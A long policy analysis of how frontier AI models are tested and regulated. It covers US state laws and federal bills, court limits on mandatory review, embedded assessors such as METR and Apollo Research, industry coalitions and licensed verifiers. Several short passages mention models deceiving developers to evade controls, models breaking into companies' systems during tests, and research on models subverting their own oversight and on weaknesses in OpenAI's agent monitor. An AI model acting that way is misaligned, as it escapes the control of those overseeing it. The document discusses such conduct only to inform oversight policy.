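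The same model could therefore face very different treatment. Suppose a chatbot trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is excellent at hacking but rarely produces offensive or politically sensitive text. In the EU, its developer would have to measure the hacking ability, judge the risk and report to the AI Office. In China, officials would see the service before its public release, but it could pass every test in the standard without anyone measuring how well it hacks. In South Korea, it would fall below the threshold, so its developer would have no special safety duties.

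A small chatbot that answers questions about the news would be far too weak to fall under the European and Korean safety rules, though its users would still have to be told that they were talking to a machine. In China, it would need a filing or a registration before it could open to the public.

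## State laws and federal bills in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on testing frontier models, so the general rules that bind American developers come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier-model law since September 2025. These disclosure laws require developers to publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they set no test that a model has to pass.

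### What a disclosure law can do

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons and to withhold any model that answers more than 60% correctly. A disclosure law requires the developer to publish that commitment and keep it. The state can fine the developer for skipping the test or lying about the score. But the developer may still release a model that scores 59%, even if every outside expert thinks the limit should have been 30%.

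A developer now risks a penalty if it breaks its commitments, which is an improvement on a purely voluntary framework. The drawback is that vague commitments carry less legal risk than precise ones.

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state bills by the think tank CSIS, found that states had passed modest laws that mirrored existing industry practice, while the strictest bills had failed. The best-known bill to fail was California's SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

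### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in South Korea's law. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by computing power, but lawmakers switched to revenue in March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows both laws.

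| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
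| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Mostly takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the three main duties under SB 53: publishing a framework, publishing a transparency report on each new model, and reporting critical safety incidents to the state. In the framework, a large developer must explain how it sets and checks its risk thresholds, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. If it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

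In the transparency report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. It apparently does not have to name them, so it could still credit a test to an anonymous "partner", as Anthropic did in its Mythos 5.1 system card. Large developers also send the state regular, unpublished summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

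Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California but only 72 hours in New York. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt when models broke into real companies' systems during tests in summer 2026, so California could not have required a report on that ground. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

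New York lawmakers dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act during negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that they removed whistleblower protections and lowered the fines. But New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department could make vague frameworks more specific without a new statute.

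Illinois became the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Much of the technology industry lobbied against the bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework. In the earlier example, they would check that the developer asked all 200 questions and applied the 60% limit, but they would not have to decide whether 60% was sensible.

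### Challenges to the state laws

The best-known company lawsuit over a California AI transparency law challenges AB 2013, not SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

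The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, because developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish. The forced-speech argument is more serious. American courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts, but are more suspicious of laws that make a company give its opinion on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law that made social media companies explain how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. A report that someone stole a model's weights is plainly factual, but a company's account of how much catastrophic risk it finds acceptable is closer to an opinion, so that part of SB 53 would be easier to attack.

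President Trump also moved against state AI laws on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

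An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block a state law, federal lawyers have to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has not passed a statute on frontier AI safety. They could argue that the law places too heavy a burden on trade between states, but the Supreme Court made this harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California rule on how farmers keep pigs even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. The surest way to remove the state laws is therefore for Congress to override them.

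### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It also covered areas such as workforce training and international standards, and it relied on independent organisations to check the safety work of frontier model developers (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026)). The Institute for Law & AI (2026) considered it the best federal framework so far, but concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good because it would override state laws.

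In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and had not become law by early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York law takes effect, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups, each with more duties than the one before:

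- Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish a safety framework that meets minimum federal requirements, and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.
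- A very large developer must also hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the developer's protections are good enough. The limits here are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years.

Because the federal bill counts spending, it would cover some start-ups that face lighter requirements under California's SB 53. A laboratory that spent $2 billion over three years and earned $100 million would count as large under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

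The bill also defines incidents more broadly than SB 53. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, and any theft of the model's weights. The break-ins of summer 2026 might well have qualified, though the bill does not define "loss of control". The maximum fine is $1 million per day for each violation, so a large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

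Licensed verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's protections are adequate, which Illinois's auditors do not. The bill gives them a cost-benefit standard: a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is

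0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion,

so the model passes easily, although many people would refuse that gamble. The result also depends on the 1%, and no current benchmark or uplift study can measure such a probability with any confidence.

The bill doesn't mention CAISI. The Commerce Department could read the verifiers' full reports and order extra assessments, but it would not gain the right to test models itself. Government testers would still depend on voluntary agreements.

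Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it, whereas the European Commission can itself designate a smaller model.

### How the FRONTIER Act would block a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without real human oversight, or evading control.

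The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
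3. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

A company that violates an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and people who deliberately violate one could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer and anyone working with the developer, but not unaffiliated people who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

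Under this process, an episode like the June 2026 action against Anthropic, in which export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, might never reach a court. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer that gave in on day 18 would usually get no ruling. The public might not see the provisional order either, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. But the developer would learn the grounds for the order and what would end it, and congressional committees would receive a copy within three days.

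The bill would also make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from an adversary. Anthropic said the June letter did not explain the security concern in detail, so a court might have struggled to decide whether such a rule applied to the letter.

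### Rival federal proposals

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating their own bill but had not published a text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This goes beyond disclosure, because a company could follow its own framework exactly and still fail to meet the duty.

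Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress.

| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks | The developer, with outside auditors and, for the largest companies, licensed verifiers | Disputed; Klobuchar wants government experts to help verify and test models | Outside evaluators, who would need no licence |
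| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | The government, with the extent of its power still under discussion | A court, at the government's request |
| On what proof | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A judgement that the model is unsafe, which the developer can challenge in court | Evidence that convinces the court of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State law | Overrides rules on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some state laws; Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |

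The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill would both let the government block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act keeps the model blocked while the developer objects, whereas Anthropic's bill keeps it available until the government has persuaded a judge. If officials are wrong, a developer under the FRONTIER Act could lose up to 45 days of business under a provisional order, and months more under a final order, because a court challenge does not automatically suspend a final order. Anthropic's bill could leave a dangerous model in use while the government waits for a judge, even though the risk is imminent. A compromise would let an order take effect immediately but require the government to defend it before a judge within a few days.

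The word "imminent" also makes the standard in both bills very hard to meet. Testers more often find that a model could help an attacker than that a particular disaster is close. UK AISI's results on Zero Energy, its simulated company network, are strong evidence of hacking ability, but an official would still need to explain why that ability made a catastrophe imminent.

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June. It proposes federal rules that would displace state laws, certified outside assessors, and new ways to measure dangers such as loss of control. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, criticises the order in which this would happen, noting that the evaluation methods and the certified assessors do not yet exist. Congress can override state laws with one vote, but building a system of competent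 assessors takes years. If Congress overrode the state laws first, neither the states nor the federal government would have working rules in the meantime.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger controls on development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, with some evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

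That plan would give testers time to examine a model before its developer relied on it for further research. A review tied to public release would miss that stage. But someone would have to decide what counted as "much stronger", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements instead of one large one.

### What would happen to the state laws

A valid federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk in three areas: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "new" weakens the clause, because a state could argue that it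 exempts laws already in force.

Under the FRONTIER Act, states could still protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, set conditions for their own purchases and enforce general laws such as those against fraud. The act's override of state law is much narrower than the June draft's, and the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the earlier version, according to a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan. But the June draft's override would have ended after three years, while the FRONTIER Act's has no end date. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still wanted amendments (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

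Supporters of a federal override usually argue that companies should not have to follow a different law in every state. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises how closely the three laws agree on definitions and thresholds. Developers face different deadlines for reporting incidents and will soon need an audit for Illinois, but they can meet the shortest deadline everywhere and reuse most of their documents. On present evidence, the patchwork is a modest burden for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though it would grow if many more states passed laws that did not follow the template.

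The FRONTIER Act also has the timing problem that the Institute for Security and Technology found in OpenAI's plan. Its override of state law would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. The largest would not need a licensed verifier until a year after the government had licensed one able to take on the work. If the bill became law in March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework rules that month, while the federal replacement could start as late as March 2028. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal counterpart begins.

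### Constitutional limits on mandatory review

A president would need authority from Congress to make pre-release testing compulsory. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without such authority. Congress could create a general review of new models under its power to regulate interstate commerce, as long as the review respected constitutional rights.

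Freedom of speech is the most contested of those rights, because a mandatory review could stop a developer from publishing model weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed.

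Neither case involved model weights. People who think weights are speech argue that publishing them is a way of sharing research, since other scientists can study, test and build on them. Opponents reply that a training process, not a person, sets the weights, that nobody can read them like source code, and that people mostly download them to run the model. The opponents' argument seems stronger when a company keeps its weights and sells access to the model, because it isn't publishing them, so an open-weight developer has a better claim to protection.

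If a court accepted that claim, the government could still win. Under *Corley*, it could defend a rule aimed at a model's function by showing that the rule served an important purpose and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. A rule against releasing models that can take over computer networks by themselves would fit this test fairly well, but a rule against models that explain how to grow a virus would be harder to defend because the danger lies in the information itself. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by excluding information that is already publicly available in similar form.

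A requirement for permission before publication could also be challenged under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and go promptly to court. Anthropic's bill fits those requirements better than the FRONTIER Act, under which a provisional order could last 45 days without ordinary court review. A court might find that *Freedman* does not apply to a rule about what a model does. If it did apply, an open-weight developer could use the bill's exception for constitutional claims to reach a judge sooner.

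Compulsory testing would also expose trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property but rejected most of a pesticide maker's claim over test data it had given to regulators. The company had known how the law allowed the agency to use the data when it submitted it, except for data submitted while the statute promised confidentiality. A testing law would therefore be easier to defend if it set out in advance who may see a model and what they may do with it.

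## Independent assessors and industry coalitions

Leading developers have begun letting outside assessors into their offices without waiting for Congress to require it. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The value of that pledge depends on what "independent" means.

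### Five tests of independence

An assessor can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to ask five separate questions:

- Who pays? An assessor that lives on a developer's fees may soften a finding to keep the customer.
- Who chooses the questions? An honest assessor can still mislead the public if the developer lets it examine only the safest part of the system.
- Who controls access? A developer that can withhold a model or a document can prevent an awkward finding without ever having to dispute it.
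- Who may publish? If only the company sees a warning, the company can act on it but nobody else can.
- Who can dismiss the assessor? People who expect to lose their place after a harsh report have a reason to write a mild one.

The table scores four kinds of assessor by their independence from the developer. An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside the company with some of the access its employees have.

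| | Company's own team | Paid contractor | Embedded assessor | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone else pay? | No | No | Partly. METR takes no fee but accepts free use of models | Yes |
| Does it choose its own questions? | No | Partly, within the contract | Partly, within an agreed scope | Yes, as far as its access allows |
| Is its access safe from the developer? | No | No | No | No in Britain and the US; yes in the EU, where the law gives officials access |
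| Can it publish without the developer's consent? | No | Only if the contract says so | Mostly, but the developer can redact | Depends on its agreements and the law |
| Is it safe from dismissal by the developer? | No | No | No | Yes |

The company's own team fails every test of independence, but it usually knows the model best and may do the most thorough work. Independence makes a finding easier to trust, but it doesn't make the finding more likely to be right. The table also leaves out political pressure. CAISI's staff cannot lose their jobs for displeasing OpenAI, but they now answer to the White House.

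### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started an arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. METR publishes its own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

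OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The assessors may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The arrangement also has protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing "cool-off" periods.

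Each assessor has an agreed scope. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They are studying whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

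NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting the White House Accord, which may be true, since the Accord's terms are less demanding than that pledge. A fixed scope makes a small team more likely to finish by giving it a definite question, but it also lets the developer keep assessors away from areas where it expects trouble.

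Apollo Research negotiated a partial remedy, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", meaning the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. If an assessor reports that it found no sign of subversion during training, for example, readers will be reassured unless they learn that it saw only two of twenty training runs.

Within three weeks, Apollo reported such limits. It said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it if they did, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. The public therefore knows not to read too much into a reassuring result, but Apollo still cannot examine what OpenAI withholds.

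### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

In its first big report from inside Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster research leaves less time to test each model and prepare defences before the next one arrives.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

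METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted evidence. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

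Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. An account of how a leading laboratory doubled its pace would be valuable to competitors and could speed up the whole industry, which is the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose each one serves.

METR also published an estimate that does not depend on the hidden evidence. Using Anthropic's version of a public capabilities index, it estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration quite well, but readers can be confident of a doubling only if they rely partly on METR's judgement.

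METR had less trouble with redactions earlier in the year, when it assessed the risk of misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Redaction seems to be a bigger obstacle when the evidence is commercially valuable, such as evidence about the speed of research. One remedy would be to let a second body, such as a government agency with security clearance, read the full report and state publicly whether the redactions were justified.

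METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company knew. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

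METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

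### Does METR depend on Anthropic?

The blogger SE Gyges answered an emphatic yes before the team's first report appeared. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes four main points:

- METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.
- It has about 35 staff, while Anthropic employs thousands.
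- It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which are the main thing those companies sell. Some of its funding also traces back to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

The evidence on social ties is worrying but indirect, and METR's published work counts against the idea that it simply protects its friends. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also helps other developers find problems. One of its staff and a colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses.

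The point about money is now weaker, since METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR could probably afford to buy tokens for its assessments, and it would be wise to do so. It also uses free tokens from developers for its general research and engineering, so a developer that withdrew them could disrupt much more than one report. Access is harder to replace, because METR cannot buy an unreleased model from a company that refuses to share it.

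The point about dismissal is the strongest. METR's criticisms so far have mostly concerned Anthropic's reasoning, and both METR reviews of this risk accepted that the danger was low, so Anthropic has had little reason to end the arrangement. A better test would be a finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to keep using, and METR has not published such a finding about an Anthropic model.

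### What industry coalitions contribute

Developers also work together through coalitions, which spread methods and warnings but do not police their members.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes reports on subjects such as capability assessments and safety frameworks, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about security weaknesses, attacks and dangerous new abilities. The same attack often works on several companies' models, so if Google discovers a jailbreak that also defeats Claude, Anthropic can start fixing the weakness before attackers find it.

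Taking part is voluntary, and outsiders see little of what members exchange, so they cannot tell whether a company is withholding an embarrassing weakness. The Forum cannot stop a member from releasing a model. Competition law could also make it risky for members to agree to delay their products. The Forum depends on the developers for funding, so it would fail the first test if treated as an assessor.

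MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, makes shared benchmarks. Its AILuminate test, released in December 2024, measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons publishes some practice questions but keeps the official test questions hidden.

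Most AILuminate grades compare a model with a reference system. A model earns "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. If the reference fails on 2% of questions, a model that fails on 2.8% would be "Good" and one that fails on 7% would be "Poor". This gives buyers an easy comparison, but "Good" means only that a model is about as safe as comparable models. The test covers a model's answers, not whether it can take over a network. Developers don't have to use the test or hold back a model that does badly.

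Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, one of which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but was less sure how much the model had improved at finding them in practice.

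Glasswing's partners must follow Anthropic's terms of access, so they are more tightly bound than members of the other two coalitions. But Anthropic chose the partners and decided when to release a similar model more widely. The partners are customers who test their own software, so the project is a way to reduce harm from a dangerous model, not an independent check on Anthropic's decisions.

### Federally funded research centres

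Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both helps design the cyber benchmark and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint third-party assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, which universities and non-profits run for the government. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

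These assessors work under government agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money and have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. They also have secure buildings and staff who already work with the agencies involved. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

This would largely remove dependence on developers but could replace it with dependence on the government. The NSA sponsors one of the centres on the Federation's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. It would be awkward for that centre to tell the NSA that its benchmark was poor. The government could instead use a centre with a different sponsor, such as one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Developers could still decline to submit a model, and the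 public might learn nothing about the results.

Government testers also need enough money to do their own work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* put CAISI's funding in mid-2025 at $10 million a year and proposed a larger centre that would cost $67–155 million a year to run. METR's recent funding commitments are seven times CAISI's annual funding, though they may cover several years. Even with a secure budget, an agency with too few experts has to rely on developers to explain their own models.

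### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed private verifiers. A verifier that lied could lose its licence and its whole business, which gives it a much stronger reason to be honest than a contractor has today. Private firms can also pay higher salaries than the government and hire quickly.

But each developer would choose its own verifier, and verifiers would have very few customers. Suppose six developers are large enough to need a verifier, and three verifiers share the work equally. Each verifier would then lose half its income if a single customer left. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients would risk a much smaller share of its income by offending one of them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their mortgage securities to whichever agency promised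 the best rating.

There is good experimental evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often falsely reported that a plant met the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

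The researchers made these changes together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. Rechecking results would also be harder with AI models, because a second team can measure a chimney's smoke in a day but might need weeks to repeat a model evaluation. Random assignment and central payment would be easier to copy. Congress could charge the developers a fee, pay the verifiers from it and let an agency assign them. The Federation of American Scientists has similarly proposed a neutral clearinghouse to match auditors with audits.

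### Examiners modelled on bank supervision

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Both see internal records and talk to staff every day, which helps them notice problems that a company would leave out of a formal report. But as Gyges objects, bank examiners work for the government, and the bank cannot remove them. They can also start a process that ends in an order to change a dangerous practice. METR can only publish its findings, and it depends on Anthropic for the access it needs to produce them.

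To create a real equivalent of bank supervision, Congress would have to give examiners a legal right to enter AI laboratories and inspect their models and records. Developers could still fund the examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gets most of its funding from fees those banks pay. Mandatory fees are much safer than a voluntary contract, because a bank has to pay even if it dislikes a finding.

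Even compulsory fees can cause problems if companies can choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees, competed with the Comptroller for lenders to supervise. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the office's supervision in 2007 and nearly collapsed within a year. Congress later abolished the office. AI developers should therefore not be able to choose between rival examiners, whether federal or state.

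Examiners who spend years inside one company may also come to see problems as the company does. In 2009 an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. Regulators can rotate their examiners, and US law bars senior bank examiners for one year from working for a bank they have recently supervised. Such rules would matter at least as much in AI, where developers often want to hire the people who can assess a frontier model.

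## Arguments about balancing innovation and safety

Most of the disagreement about testing is over how large its benefits and burdens are and who should bear the burdens. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that rules make a product less likely to cause harm, but can also reduce its benefits and discourage people from inventing new products. He adds that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

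| What testing does | Who pays or benefits |
|---|---|
| Delays a release | The developer earns less in the meantime, and customers wait for new abilities |
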